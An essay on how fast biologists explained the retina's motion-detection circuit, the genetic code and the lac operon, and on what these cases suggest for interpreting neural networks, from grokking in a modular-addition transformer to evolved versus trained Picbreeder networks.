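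Testing everything is impractical even when each experiment is quick. The 30 million features that Anthropic's researchers used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku form about 450 trillion pairs. At a million tests a second, checking each pair once on a single prompt would take about 14 years. Attribution graphs avoid this by covering only one prompt at a time.

Most yeast genes seem dispensable until someone changes the chemicals in the dish. Similarly, a feature in a neural network may do nothing on ordinary text but matter a great deal on one unusual kind. Interpretability researchers can try millions of texts in the time a biologist needs for a few dishes, but they will still miss this effect if none of those texts is of the right kind.

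## Fifty years on how the retina detects the direction of motion

Geneticists have thousands of genes to explain, many of which hardly anyone studies. The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, shows how long biologists can take to explain one small circuit that many laboratories want to understand. Some of its cells fire when an object moves one way across the view and stay silent when it moves the opposite way. Biologists have known this since the early 1960s, and by 1965 they had a good proposal for how the circuit detects direction. Yet in 2014 a team that had just mapped part of the circuit wrote that the problem had remained "unsolved for 50 years".

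### A veto that comes too late

In the retina, light-sensitive cells pass signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells, whose long fibres run to the brain. Horizontal cells and amacrine cells carry signals sideways. A light-sensitive cell responds in the same way whichever direction a spot of light moves, so later cells must compute the direction.

Horace Barlow and a colleague reported direction-selective ganglion cells in rabbits in 1963. In *The Mechanism of Directionally Selective Units in Rabbit's Retina*, Barlow and Levick (1965) investigated how these cells detect direction. They first flashed two spots one after the other, but the results were confusing because the spots were about a degree or more apart. They then exposed a ganglion cell to a moving edge only through a narrow slit. The cell still responded differently to the two directions when the slit was about a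 quarter of a degree wide, so the mechanism had to compare points that were close together.

They therefore tried again with two slits about a quarter of a degree apart. When they lit each slit alone, the cell's two responses added up to 8.3 impulses on average. When they lit one after the other in the cell's preferred direction, the cell fired 13.9 impulses, but in the reverse order it fired only 1.6. Since the reverse order produced fewer impulses than the two slits did separately, activity in one patch of retina had to be suppressing the response to the other.

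Barlow and Levick proposed that each patch of the retina, when lit, blocks the signal from its neighbour on one side. Suppose a ganglion cell prefers rightward motion. Light on a patch excites the cell at once. It also blocks the signal from the patch on the left, starting 10 milliseconds later and lasting for 50. A spot of light normally takes 20 milliseconds to move from one patch to the next.

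| Motion of the spot | Light reaches left patch | Veto acts on left patch | Left patch's signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightward | 0 ms | 30–80 ms | Gets through |
| Leftward | 20 ms | 10–60 ms | Blocked |
| Leftward, five times slower | 100 ms | 10–60 ms | Gets through |

The times are invented, but the last row matches a real result. The ganglion cells did not respond to motion in the wrong direction at about 5 degrees a second, but they did at 0.7. They also fired when a spot moving the wrong way paused and then started again, presumably because the veto had worn off.

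Barlow and Levick guessed, incorrectly, that horizontal cells deliver the veto to bipolar cells. They also noticed that the preferred order produced more impulses than the two slits did separately, but considered this less important than the veto. In the example above, the increase was 5.6 impulses, nearly as large as the 6.7 that the veto removed.

### The cell that delivers the veto

The veto comes from the starburst amacrine cell, whose branches spread out in all directions. Biologists had described its shape by the mid-1980s, but they knew it for releasing acetylcholine, which excites other cells. In 1988 they found that it also contains GABA, which inhibits them. By 2001 researchers had destroyed the starburst cells in mice and found that the ganglion cells lost their direction selectivity.

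Researchers still did not know how such a symmetrical cell could signal one direction. Theorists had suggested by the early 1990s that each branch might work separately. In 2002 researchers confirmed this with a two-photon microscope, which uses infrared light that the retina barely detects. They filled starburst cells with a dye that reveals calcium and saw that a branch responded more strongly when a stimulus moved outwards, from the cell body to the branch's tip, than when it moved inwards. The voltage in the cell body showed no such difference, so an electrode there would not have detected the branch's preference.

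A ganglion cell that prefers rightward motion needs a veto from starburst branches that respond to leftward motion. Briggman, Helmstaedter and Denk (2011), in *Wiring specificity in the direction-selectivity circuit of the retina*, checked whether the wiring is this selective. They recorded which direction each ganglion cell preferred in a piece of mouse retina, then imaged the same tissue slice by slice with an electron microscope and traced the connections. Starburst branches connected mainly to ganglion cells with the opposite preference. Biologists could now say which cells deliver the veto and through which connections, 46 years after Barlow and Levick proposed it.

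The next question was what makes a starburst branch directional. Kim, Greene and colleagues returned to the images from 2011 in *Space-time wiring specificity supports direction selectivity in the retina* (2014), the paper that contains the phrase about 50 years. Software divided the images into small pieces. Paid workers and volunteers on a website called EyeWire then joined the pieces into cells, partly by playing a colouring game. More than 100,000 people registered, though the top 100 players did about half the work. The team reconstructed 79 starburst cells and the fibres of 195 bipolar cells.

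One type of bipolar cell mostly touched starburst branches near the cell body, and another mostly touched them further out. Earlier recordings had shown that the near type responds 50 to 100 milliseconds later than the far type. Suppose the delay is 75 milliseconds and a spot takes the same time to travel between the two contacts. If the spot moves outwards, it reaches the slow input first and the fast one 75 milliseconds later, so both signals arrive together and add up. If it moves inwards, the signals arrive 150 milliseconds apart and have less effect. This mechanism combines excitatory signals, as did the rival scheme that Barlow and Levick had rejected for the ganglion cell.

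"Unsolved for 50 years" therefore needs some qualification. By 2014 biologists had largely explained how a ganglion cell comes to prefer one direction of motion, and were asking the same question about the cell that inhibits it. EyeWire itself announced only that its players had helped uncover "one of the mechanisms".

### More mechanisms than anyone needed

Kim and colleagues had measured where cells touched, because the stain in their tissue didn't show the structures that identify a synapse. *Species-specific wiring for direction selectivity in the mammalian retina* (Ding, Smith and colleagues, 2016) used tissue in which those structures were visible. In its data, the supposedly near type of bipolar cell overlapped with the far type, which would weaken the proposed mechanism, although another pair of types was better separated.

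Ding and colleagues also found that starburst cells, which inhibit one another, are wired differently in mice and rabbits. The connections between them are close to the cell body in mice but mostly towards the tips of the branches in rabbits. Ding and colleagues built a computer model of the mouse circuit and then moved the connections outwards, as in a rabbit. The rabbit version distinguished directions well only when motion across the retina was faster than about 500 micrometres a second, while the mouse version still worked at 100.

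The difference makes sense because a rabbit's eye is about five times as wide as a mouse's. One degree of the view covers 150 micrometres of a rabbit's retina and 30 micrometres of a mouse's, so both limits come to about 3.3 degrees a second. The team then recorded from real mouse cells, which distinguished directions at the low speeds the model had predicted. Biologists had a predictive model of this part of the circuit by 2016.

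Researchers had proposed several other explanations for the branches' preference. Hausselt, Euler and colleagues (2007), in *A Dendrite-Autonomous Mechanism for Direction Selectivity in Retinal Starburst Amacrine Cells*, found a mechanism that operates within a single branch. Others thought neighbouring starburst cells produce the preference by inhibiting one another. But when experimenters blocked the proposed mechanisms one at a time, the preference usually remained.

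Hanson, Sethuramanujam and colleagues (2019), in *Retinal direction selectivity in the absence of asymmetric starburst amacrine cell responses*, blocked two mechanisms at once. They bred mice whose starburst cells couldn't inhibit one another in the usual way, used drugs to cut off the input from bipolar cells, and stimulated the starburst cells directly with bright light. On a scale from 0 (equal responses to motion in every direction) to 1, the direction selectivity of the starburst cells' inhibitory output was 0.33 in ordinary mice and 0.28 in the specially bred ones. It fell to 0.07 when both mechanisms were blocked.

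The ganglion cells should then have received strong inhibition whichever way the stimulus moved. Yet they remained about as selective as before and preferred the same directions, though they fired for a shorter time. Hanson and colleagues attribute this to the two chemicals that starburst cells release. Acetylcholine reaches a ganglion cell from starburst cells on all sides, but GABA comes mainly from one side. Excitation therefore arrives before inhibition when a stimulus moves in the preferred direction, and they arrive together when it moves the other way. This mechanism is close to the veto proposed in 1965, and it doesn't require the starburst branches themselves to be direction-selective.

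The conditions were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how much this second mechanism contributes to normal vision. The team did find similar differences in timing when the retina responded to light normally. But other researchers had blocked acetylcholine and seen no apparent effect on how the ganglion cells signal direction. That could mean acetylcholine is unimportant, or that the starburst branches' preference is enough without it.

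Research is slower when several mechanisms can each produce the same result, because a researcher who blocks only one may wrongly conclude that it does nothing. The two halves of a mouse's brain can mislead researchers in the same way. To avoid this mistake, researchers have to block several mechanisms at once, which in the retina meant combining a breeding programme, drugs and light-activated proteins.

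### Monkeys and what remains open

Biologists searched for direction-selective ganglion cells in primates for decades without finding any, and many thought that primates work out direction only in the brain. Kim, Peterson and colleagues (2022) found them in macaque monkeys, as reported in *Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina*. The cells make up about 1.5 per cent of macaque ganglion cells, compared with about 12 per cent in other mammals, so earlier researchers could easily have missed them. The team had no genetic markers to make the cells glow, so they injected dye into the parts of the brain that ganglion cells connect to, let it travel back to the retina, and picked out cells with the right shape.

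A year later, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues used records of which genes are active in single cells to identify a candidate for another type (*An ON-type direction-selective ganglion cell in primate retina*, 2023). Both teams knew what to look for because they knew the circuit in mice and rabbits, even though the numbers of cells were very different.

Biologists now broadly agree on the main circuit, in which starburst cells inhibit a ganglion cell when something moves opposite to the direction that cell responds to most strongly (Calbiague-Garcia, Varro and colleagues, 2025, *The mysterious middlemen making your vision pop*). They still disagree about how much each mechanism contributes. *Unraveling the role of asymmetric excitatory and inhibitory synaptic inputs* (2026) tries to separate the effects of excitation and inhibition on the ganglion cell, which is difficult because the cell's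 branches can produce electrical spikes of their own. Researchers are also still studying how the ganglion cells work as a group. Mice have four main types, which respond most strongly to directions at right angles to one another. *Direction-selective retinal ganglion cells encode motion direction uniformly* (Paris, Hubert and colleagues, 2026) finds that together they signal diagonal motion as well as motion in any other direction.

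The rest of the retina is much less well understood. Mice have about 60 types of amacrine cell, and Calbiague-Garcia and colleagues report that biologists have characterised only a handful. In June 2026, Ströh, Ebert and colleagues released a new map in *Eyewire II* to help identify the mouse retina's cell types and circuits. Biologists therefore explained much of how the retina detects the direction of motion before they had a complete list of its cell types.

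### What caused the delay

Most of the 1965 proposal was right. The comparison takes place between close neighbours, inhibition comes from one side, and its timing matters. This suggests that biologists spent most of the following decades waiting for tools. If so, the right idea should usually have come well before the measurement that confirmed it, and that measurement should have come fairly soon after the tool that made it possible.

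The first two big steps fit this reasonably well. Theorists suggested that starburst branches work separately, and about ten years passed before anyone observed it. Two-photon microscopes had existed since 1990, but researchers first used one to record responses to light in a working retina in 1999, three years before that observation. Finding the selective wiring required an electron microscope that could automatically image and slice a block of tissue. Researchers introduced one in 2004, and Briggman and colleagues published the wiring result seven years later. They blamed technical limits for the lack of earlier data.

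More recent work fits less well. The theory that starburst branches combine slow and fast inputs dates from 2014, when a fluorescent sensor that could test it already existed. But tests gave conflicting results until Srivastava, de Rosenroll and colleagues (2022), in *Spatiotemporal properties of glutamate input support direction selectivity in the dendrites*, put the sensor into starburst cells and measured the input along single branches. Inputs near the cell body lasted longer than those further out. The difference was clearest with fairly large spots of light and disappeared with rapidly flickering patterns. A model suggested that the difference matters mainly for slow motion. Researchers needed the right stimulus as well as the right tool. Barlow and Levick had the same problem when they put their first two spots too far apart.

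An idea that turned out to be right is also easy to overrate, because in 1965 it was one of several. Barlow and Levick listed other places where the veto might act. One was a single branch of the ganglion cell, which is closer to the modern account than the horizontal cells they chose. Theory gave biologists a short list of possibilities, but they needed better tools to choose between them. With those tools, they repeatedly found that more than one was correct, which few early proposals had allowed for.

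Waiting for genetic markers caused a smaller part of the delay. Researchers needed genetic methods to selectively destroy or alter starburst cells in mice, but the macaque team did its work without them.

### Which delays would remain

Someone studying a neural network wouldn't have to wait for any of these tools, and could measure the equivalent of a starburst branch's slow and fast inputs on the first day.

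Redundant mechanisms would still be hard to identify. If researchers have five candidate mechanisms, there are 31 ways to silence one or more of them, and software can test them all quickly. But without candidates, there are far too many combinations to test, as there are with pairs of features in a large language model. Faster experiments help most once researchers have a short list. For the retina, that list came from careful experiments with a few well-chosen stimuli.

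Researchers also have to decide how much detail an explanation needs. Barlow and Levick explained the procedure two years after the cells were discovered in rabbits, but the wiring wasn't worked out until 2011, so a forecast based on this circuit could be two years or nearly fifty, depending on the detail required. Barlow and Levick's account was already useful because it explained why very slow motion in the wrong direction gets past the veto. But it couldn't explain how mice and rabbits respond to similar speeds across their field of view when their eyes differ so much in size. To explain this, Ding and colleagues had to know where on each branch the connections were.

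## Why the genetic code and the lac operon were solved quickly

Biologists don't always need decades to understand a system. Between 1961 and 1966 they worked out the genetic code, the rules by which cells translate genes into proteins. In 1961, François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained how bacteria switch on the lac operon, the group of genes they use to digest lactose. Students still learn both causal explanations in much the same form. Both came more than 30 years before biologists sequenced the genome of E. coli, the bacterium used in this work. If progress in biology is usually slow, we need to explain why these two problems were different.

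### Guessing the code

After James Watson and Francis Crick published the double-helix structure of DNA in 1953, scientists wanted to know how its four bases could specify the 20 amino acids in proteins. Pairs of bases give only 16 combinations, which is too few, while triplets give 64. Several people tried to deduce the rest of the code.

According to Stegmann (2016), the cosmologist George Gamow submitted the first model based on the double helix that October. He thought amino acids attached directly to DNA, at sites that shared bases with neighbouring sites. An overlapping code like this limits which amino acids can follow one another, but real proteins turned out to have no such limits.

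In 1957 Crick and two colleagues suggested a cleverer scheme. A gene has no spaces between its triplets, so a cell might start reading in the wrong place. They supposed that a triplet read from the wrong place never stands for an amino acid. This rules out AAA, because a cell could start at several places in AAAAAA and still read AAA. It also rules out CCC, GGG and TTT, which leaves 60 triplets. These form 20 sets of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC, which all appear when any one of them repeats. Only one triplet in each set can have a meaning, so the code can specify at most 20 amino acids, which is the number in the standard genetic code.

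The scheme was wrong, as Edge's *Beautiful, Elegant, And … Absolutely Wrong* recounts. Hayes writes in *Ode to the Code* that the real code was a slight disappointment after some of the theorists' inventions.

Alexander Dounce guessed early, and correctly, that three adjacent bases in RNA, the molecule into which cells copy their genes, stand for one amino acid. Marshall Nirenberg mentions this proposal in his Nobel lecture, *The genetic code* (1968). But nobody could test it yet, so there was no good reason to prefer it to other guesses.

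### Reading in threes

Crick, Barnett and colleagues (1961), in *General Nature of the Genetic Code for Proteins*, found a test. They used a virus that can grow on one strain of E. coli only if a certain gene works, and studied mutations that add bases to that gene or remove them. If cells read bases in threes from a fixed starting point, one extra base spoils every later triplet, as an extra letter does here:

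| Change | Reading |
|---|---|
| None | THE FAT OWL ATE ONE BUG |
| One letter added | THX EFA TOW LAT EON EBU G |
| One added, one removed | THX EFA TWL ATE ONE BUG |
| Three added | THX EFX ATX OWL ATE ONE BUG |

The team called its first mutation "plus" and the mutations that cancelled it "minus". Two mutations of the same type should not restore the gene, and none of the 14 pairs tested did. The team then correctly predicted which of 28 plus-and-minus pairs would work, allowing for places where the shifted reading would create an unacceptable triplet. Finally, it combined three mutations of the same type, and all six of these triple mutants grew. This suggested that cells read the bases in threes, or possibly in a multiple of three.

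Part of this evidence was weaker than it looked. Losick (2025), in *Revisiting a Breathtaking Publication in the History of Molecular Biology*, points out that sequencing in 1987 showed that one "minus" mutation was an insertion of two bases, not a deletion of one. The triple mutant that included it therefore had a net change of 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 bases, which would restore the gene whether cells read bases in threes, fours or fives. The conclusion that cells read in threes survives because the same mutation also restored the gene when combined with an insertion of one base, a net change of 2 + 1 = 3.

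### Protein in a test tube

Crick's team could not tell which triplet stood for which amino acid. Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei, at the US National Institutes of Health, found a way to tell by using the contents of broken E. coli cells to make protein in a test tube. An enzyme that destroys DNA stopped the cells' own genes from supplying new RNA, so protein production soon depended on the RNA the researchers added.

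Nirenberg and Matthaei added artificial RNA made only of the base U, which RNA uses in place of T, and made one amino acid at a time radioactive to see which ones entered the protein. In *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli* (1961), the reading for phenylalanine rose from 44 to 39,800 counts a minute, while the readings for the other amino acids hardly changed. So UUU, which had no meaning in the 1957 scheme, stands for phenylalanine.

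Nirenberg took about two years to set up the system. In *Deciphering the genetic code* (2004), he recalls that a colleague he admired called the plan "suicidal". He and Matthaei then learned to freeze the cell extracts for later use and to collect the protein on filters, which let them do in one day what had taken eight to ten days.

Researchers in two other laboratories had the same idea but tried RNA made only of A. It does produce a protein, but the protein stays dissolved in the acid they used to collect it, so they saw nothing. One of them spent a year trying.

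### Working out codons from a mixture

A codon is a triplet of bases that stands for an amino acid or marks the end of a protein. Researchers could not yet make RNA with a chosen sequence, but they could mix two bases in a known proportion and let an enzyme join them at random. Matthaei, Jones and colleagues (1962), in *Characteristics and Composition of RNA Coding Units*, explain how to learn about codons from this random RNA. With three Us for every G, the chance of UUU is 3/4 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 27/64, and the chance of UUG is 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 9/64.

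| Triplet | Chance | Relative to UUU |
|---|---|---|
| UUU | 27/64 | 100 |
| UUG, UGU or GUU (each) | 9/64 | 33 |
| UGG, GUG or GGU (each) | 3/64 | 11 |
| GGG | 1/64 | 4 |

If random RNA contains three Us for every G, an amino acid that enters the protein a third as often as phenylalanine probably has a codon with two Us and a G. Cysteine should enter at this rate, since we now know that its only codon in this mixture is UGU. Tryptophan, whose codon is UGG, should enter a ninth as often as phenylalanine. The method can't reveal the order of the bases, because UUG, UGU and GUU are equally common.

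Changing the proportions of bases also helped check that codons have three bases. In a mixture of A and C, let p be the share of C. A codon with two Cs and an A has a chance of p²(1 − p), which is highest when p is two-thirds, while a two-base codon with one of each has a chance of p(1 − p), which is highest when p is a half. In Nirenberg's experiments, the amino acid histidine followed the pattern for two Cs and an A.

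Some of the early results were wrong. Matthaei and colleagues correctly argued that codons must have at least three bases, but part of their evidence was that alanine seemed to need three different ones, and later experiments showed that C and G alone are enough. Still, a second method confirmed 43 of the roughly 50 codon compositions found with random mixtures.

Marshall Nirenberg and Philip Leder used pieces of RNA only three bases long. In 1964 they found that the triplet UUU makes a ribosome, the part of the cell that builds proteins, bind to phenylalanine and its carrier molecule, but UU does not. There are 1,280 ways to pair 64 triplets with 20 amino acids, and eleven people made the triplets and tested them in about a year.

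Har Gobind Khorana's group instead made RNA with known repeating sequences. A repeating UC, for example, produced a protein in which serine and leucine alternated, as expected if cells read three letters at a time, UCU and then CUC. Reading two at a time would give only one amino acid. In his Nobel lecture, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis and the Genetic Code*, Khorana says that chemists could make short DNA chains in a chosen order only from the early 1960s.

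In 1961 Crick and colleagues wrote that the genetic code might well be solved within a year. By about 1966 biologists had assigned all 64 triplets, 61 that code for amino acids and three that mark the end of a protein. The National Library of Medicine's *Translating the Code of Life and the Nobel Prize, 1962-1968* reports that at a conference in 1966 the biologist Geoffrey Zubay recalled the 1961 forecast but still called the pace "miraculously fast".

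### How bacteria switch on their lactose genes

E. coli makes large amounts of the lactose-splitting enzyme only when lactose is available. Some mutants make it all the time. Jacob and Monod traced this to faults in a gene called i, which is separate from z, the gene for the enzyme. Either the faulty i gene produced something that switched z on, or the normal i gene produced something that switched z off.

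They worked with the American biochemist Arthur Pardee and found out by mating bacteria. A donor passes DNA to a recipient but almost nothing else. The donors had normal copies of i and z, the recipients had faulty copies of both, and there was no lactose.

1. Before mating, neither strain made the enzyme. The donors had no lactose, and the recipients had no working z gene.
2. Within minutes of receiving the normal z gene, the recipients started making the enzyme, so nothing inside them was switching the gene off.
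3. After an hour or so they stopped, and they started again only when the researchers added an inducer, a chemical that acts like lactose. If the faulty i gene had been producing an "on" signal, it should have kept doing so. Instead, the normal i gene had apparently had time to produce an "off" signal.
4. When normal recipients received the faulty genes, they made no enzyme without an inducer. The cells had the same combination of genes as before, but the "off" signal was already present.

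Jacob and Monod called the "off" signal a repressor. They also studied mutants that made the enzyme constantly despite a normal i gene, using partial diploids, which are bacteria with a second copy of a few genes. *Repressor and Its Action* describes the crucial finding that these mutations affected only the genes on the same piece of DNA. A fault in the repressor should affect both copies, because the repressor moves around the cell. Jacob and Monod concluded that the mutations were in the site where the repressor acts, which they called the operator.

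Jacob, Monod and two colleagues named the operon in a short 1960 note, *The operon* (English translation, 2005). Jacob and Monod published the full model a year later. In that model, an inducer inactivates the repressor, which allows the cell to copy the lactose genes into RNA.

Nobody had yet seen a repressor, and Jacob and Monod suspected that it was RNA. In 1966 Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated the repressor by searching E. coli for a molecule that bound a radioactive inducer, and found that it was a protein.

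Biologists went on adding to the model for decades. The Scientist's *The lac Operon* reports that they didn't identify the natural inducer until 1972. It is allolactose, which the cell makes from lactose with the small amount of enzyme it already has. The repressor also couldn't fully explain why bacteria with both glucose and lactose use the glucose first. Around 1970 biologists isolated another protein, which helps switch on the lactose genes when glucose is scarce. In the 1980s they found that the repressor can bind two stretches of DNA at once, bending the DNA between them into a loop. They published the repressor's full structure in 1996, 35 years after the model. By then they also knew that many genes depend on activators, although Jacob and Monod had expected repressors to be the general rule.

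### What made them fast

How quickly these problems were solved depends on when we start counting. Monod had described bacteria using up glucose before lactose by 1941, 20 years before the operon model, but he and his colleagues published the decisive bacterial mating experiments only in 1959. Biologists finished deciphering the genetic code 13 years after the discovery of the double helix, but only five years after they deciphered the first codon. In both cases, it took a long time to find the right experiment, and progress was quick after that.

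Both problems had small answers made of separate pieces. The genetic code is a table of 64 entries, so researchers knew when they had finished. For the lac operon, they used bacterial matings to decide between two explanations. The results were usually easy to read because a virus either grew or didn't, and the right amino acid could raise a radioactivity count 900-fold. The experiments were also cheap to repeat.

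Researchers could also isolate one step. Nirenberg's extract made protein without the rest of a living cell's activity, and Jacob and Monod's mutants each changed a single part of the switch. For the code, one method worked for nearly every entry in the table. By contrast, biologists studying what genes do often need a new experiment for each gene, and that work has lasted decades.

Competition may also have helped. Nirenberg visited his main rival, Severo Ochoa of New York University, to suggest that they cooperate or divide the problem, but they couldn't agree on how. Nirenberg later found to his "horror" that he enjoyed competing, and he thought it made him more focused. But only a few groups were involved, and about 20 people in Nirenberg's laboratory worked on the code.

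These two successes show only that slow progress isn't inevitable, and sceptics can object that people remember them because they were easy. But the genetic code didn't look easy in the 1950s, when very clever people failed to deduce it.

The features that seem to have helped could be coincidences, since we found them by looking at successes. The slow cases provide a rough check. Retina researchers had a narrow question and a clear signal but still took about 50 years, partly because several mechanisms could produce the same result. This suggests that isolating one step matters more than having a clear signal, though there are too few cases to be sure.

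### A network that adds on a clock

Some problems in interpretability have the same features. The best-known example is the small network that learned clock arithmetic, which Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues explained in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, so the answer is 37. There are only 12,769 possible questions, and the network saw 30 per cent of them in training.

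At first it memorised the training questions and failed on the rest. Thousands of training rounds later, it rather suddenly began to answer the others correctly, an effect called grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that it had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle, like hours on a clock. For a number a, it represents cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is the number of times the circle goes round as a runs from 0 to 113. It then combines two numbers using a rule from school trigonometry:

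cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

A matching rule gives the sine. The network uses the sine and cosine to score each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With k = 1, the next number would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. The network avoids such near-ties by using five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and the next number about −2.

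The team found these wave patterns in the weights and activations, then tested them by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while removing all the others together slightly improved it. The team could also explain why performance on new questions had jumped suddenly during training. The circular method had been growing gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and the jump came as training removed the memorised part.

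This is a causal account by any reasonable standard, and it came quickly. Researchers at OpenAI drew wide attention to grokking in January 2022, and Nanda posted the main explanation that August. The problem had nearly every advantage the genetic code had. Each answer was right or wrong, the researchers could test every possible input, and the network only did addition. As with the code, researchers learned how the system worked by examining it, and few theorists would have guessed the answer.

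### Where large models differ

Researchers can repeat experiments on language models just as easily, and some questions about these models have simple answers. Researchers have already partly explained how a model closes nested lists and how one names the capital of the state containing Dallas.

However, a small answer doesn't guarantee that a problem will be solved quickly. Addition also has one right answer, yet Mueller and colleagues found at best weak signs of a carried digit in ordinary language models. Those models use the same parts for addition and many other tasks, so researchers can't isolate the calculation as easily as in a network that only adds.

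Questions about a model's intentions lack more of these advantages. Nobody has a list of the goals a model might have, comparable to the list of 64 triplets. A false statement can look the same whether it is a lie or a mistake. Researchers can create examples by training a model to deceive, but they can't be sure that a model that learned to deceive on its own would work the same way.

Even with the complete genetic code, biologists who read a gene's sequence learned only which amino acids its protein contains, not what the protein does. Some interpretability researchers might hope for a similar small set of rules for reading any part of any network. Such rules would save them from inventing a new method for each part, but might not show them what the part does.

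## Whether trained networks are as tangled as evolved organisms

A small set of rules for reading neural networks could exist only if training leaves some order in them, and developers don't normally train for order. Gradient descent, the standard training method, keeps whatever reduces a network's errors, while natural selection keeps whatever helps organisms leave descendants. Neither process favors systems that people can understand, but they search in very different ways, so they may not produce equally tangled results. Both have produced some surprisingly tidy systems and some baffling ones.

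### Two ways of keeping what works

Gradient descent uses the measured error to adjust every weight at once. Suppose a unit receives the numbers 3 and 2, with weights of 0.5 and −1, so its total is −0.5 when it should be 1. The total is 1.5 too low. For a single unit like this, the rule is:

change in weight = step size × shortfall × input

With a step size of 0.05, the first weight rises by 0.05 × 1.5 × 3 = 0.225 and the second by 0.15. The new total is 0.725 × 3 − 0.85 × 2 = 0.475, about two-thirds of the way to the target.

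Evolution would instead make copies of the whole network with random changes, test each copy and keep the best. This works well enough for two weights. With n weights, though, a random change makes the network worse half the time, and when it helps, it typically achieves only about 1/√n of the improvement of a gradient step of the same size. For a billion weights, that is about 1/30,000.

It isn't clear whether evolution or gradient descent should produce more tangled systems. A mutation that alters many traits at once usually harms at least one of them, so selection may favour organisms whose parts can change separately. Gradient descent can adjust a billion weights together, so it depends less on keeping parts separate. On the other hand, organisms carry remnants of their ancestors. A nerve that controls the giraffe's voice box runs from the brain down into the chest and back up the neck,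 a detour of several metres along a route that was direct in fish. A network normally starts from random weights, so it has no such history unless developers build it from an older model.

Organisms also have to grow. About 20,000 human genes can't specify the brain's 100 trillion connections one by one, so development reuses the same instructions many times, which is why bodies have matching sides and repeated segments. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* compares this to weight sharing in image networks. But engineers usually decide which weights a network will share, whereas the reuse of genes evolved.

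### Tidy and untidy products of evolution

Biologists have found a good deal of order in cells. In 2002, Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel searched for small wiring patterns, or motifs, in the network of genes that switch one another on and off in E. coli. One motif, the feed-forward loop, appeared about 40 times, several times more often than in randomly rewired versions of the network. In this loop, gene X switches on gene Y, and X and Y together control gene Z. If Z needs both, a brief burst of activity in X doesn't switch it on, because the burst ends before enough of Y's protein has built up. Alon's group later confirmed this in living bacteria. Anyone who understands one such loop has a good first guess about how the others work.

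Trained networks contain some of the same patterns as evolved organisms. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* describes an image network in which units that detect left-facing dog heads and units that detect right-facing ones inhibit each other, much like the two genes in a genetic "toggle switch", which shut each other off.

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Alon showed how evolution might produce this kind of order by evolving simulated electronic circuits. One goal was to report whether input X differed from Y and input Z also differed from W. When the goal never changed, evolution found circuits that worked but had no clear parts. Kashtan and Alon then switched every 20 generations between this goal and a similar one, in which either difference was enough. The circuits now developed separate modules for the two comparisons, and after each switch evolution had to change only the part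 that combined them. When the goal stopped changing, the modules soon disappeared.

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, had already shown that evolving toward a fixed goal can produce a strange design. In 1996 he evolved a circuit on a real chip to tell a low tone from a high one, using a 10 by 10 block of reconfigurable cells and no clock. After a few thousand generations it worked almost perfectly, using only about a third of the cells. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson disabled them. The same design worked less well on another part of the chip, so it evidently relied on physical peculiarities of the silicon where it had evolved. Thompson and a colleague later explained much of how it worked, but only after a long investigation.

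A neural network's workings can't be hidden in this way, because its program defines every route by which one unit affects another. Its disorder must be in the weights, all of which researchers can at least see. Kashtan and Alon's result may matter more for networks, since it suggests that how orderly a system becomes depends on how the goal changes as well as on the search method.

### One picture, two networks

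The most direct comparison of evolved and trained networks comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that took the position of a point and returned its colour. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose the ones they liked, and the site made new ones by randomly changing the networks behind the chosen pictures. Over many rounds, people turned abstract blobs into pictures of recognisable things.

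*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines three of these evolved networks, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple. The researchers rearranged each network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed, then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same picture. The trained skull looks identical to the evolved one. Because the only input is a position, the researchers could also show each unit's response to every possible input as a picture, which nobody can do for a language model.

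In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and stays, and different units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. The network builds the skull from only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, the units' pictures are irregular patchworks, and the two halves don't match until the final layer. When Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time, some weights in the evolved network opened the mouth or closed one eye, while every weight they varied in the trained network just distorted the skull.

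They call the trained network's representation fractured because it handles one idea (here, the shape of half a face) separately in several places, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. This is different from superposition. Even if Cammarata is right that most units in a language model have one main function, the model could still do the same calculation in several places in slightly different ways.

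The contrast between the networks is striking, but the comparison has weaknesses. Kumar and colleagues judged order mainly by eye, without quantifying it, and studied only three of the thousands of pictures on the site. The evolved networks could also use unusual functions, including one that makes a pattern symmetrical in a single step, but the trained copies had the same functions available, and networks built from more standard units came out just as messy. The researchers also checked that the disorder didn't simply result from looking at single units instead of combinations of them.

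The bigger problem is that the pictures were chosen by people, who like symmetry and could keep any picture that seemed promising. Natural selection involves no such preferences. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that evolved networks towards the Picbreeder images as fixed targets, with no people involved. These networks needed more units and connections than the originals, which hints at the same disorder. So the comparison is better evidence about the effect of the route to a solution than about evolution. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything that looked like a face, and later changes built on it, whereas gradient descent optimised directly for the finished picture.

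A network that draws one picture also has no new cases to handle, so it is under less pressure to learn a general rule than a language model is. Kumar and colleagues do find hints of fracture in language models. GPT-3, from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers, but got the total wrong when the same numbers referred to chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets both right, but we can't tell from its answers alone whether it learned a single way of adding or enough separate ones to cover the common cases.

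### Measuring the tangle by what a network forgets

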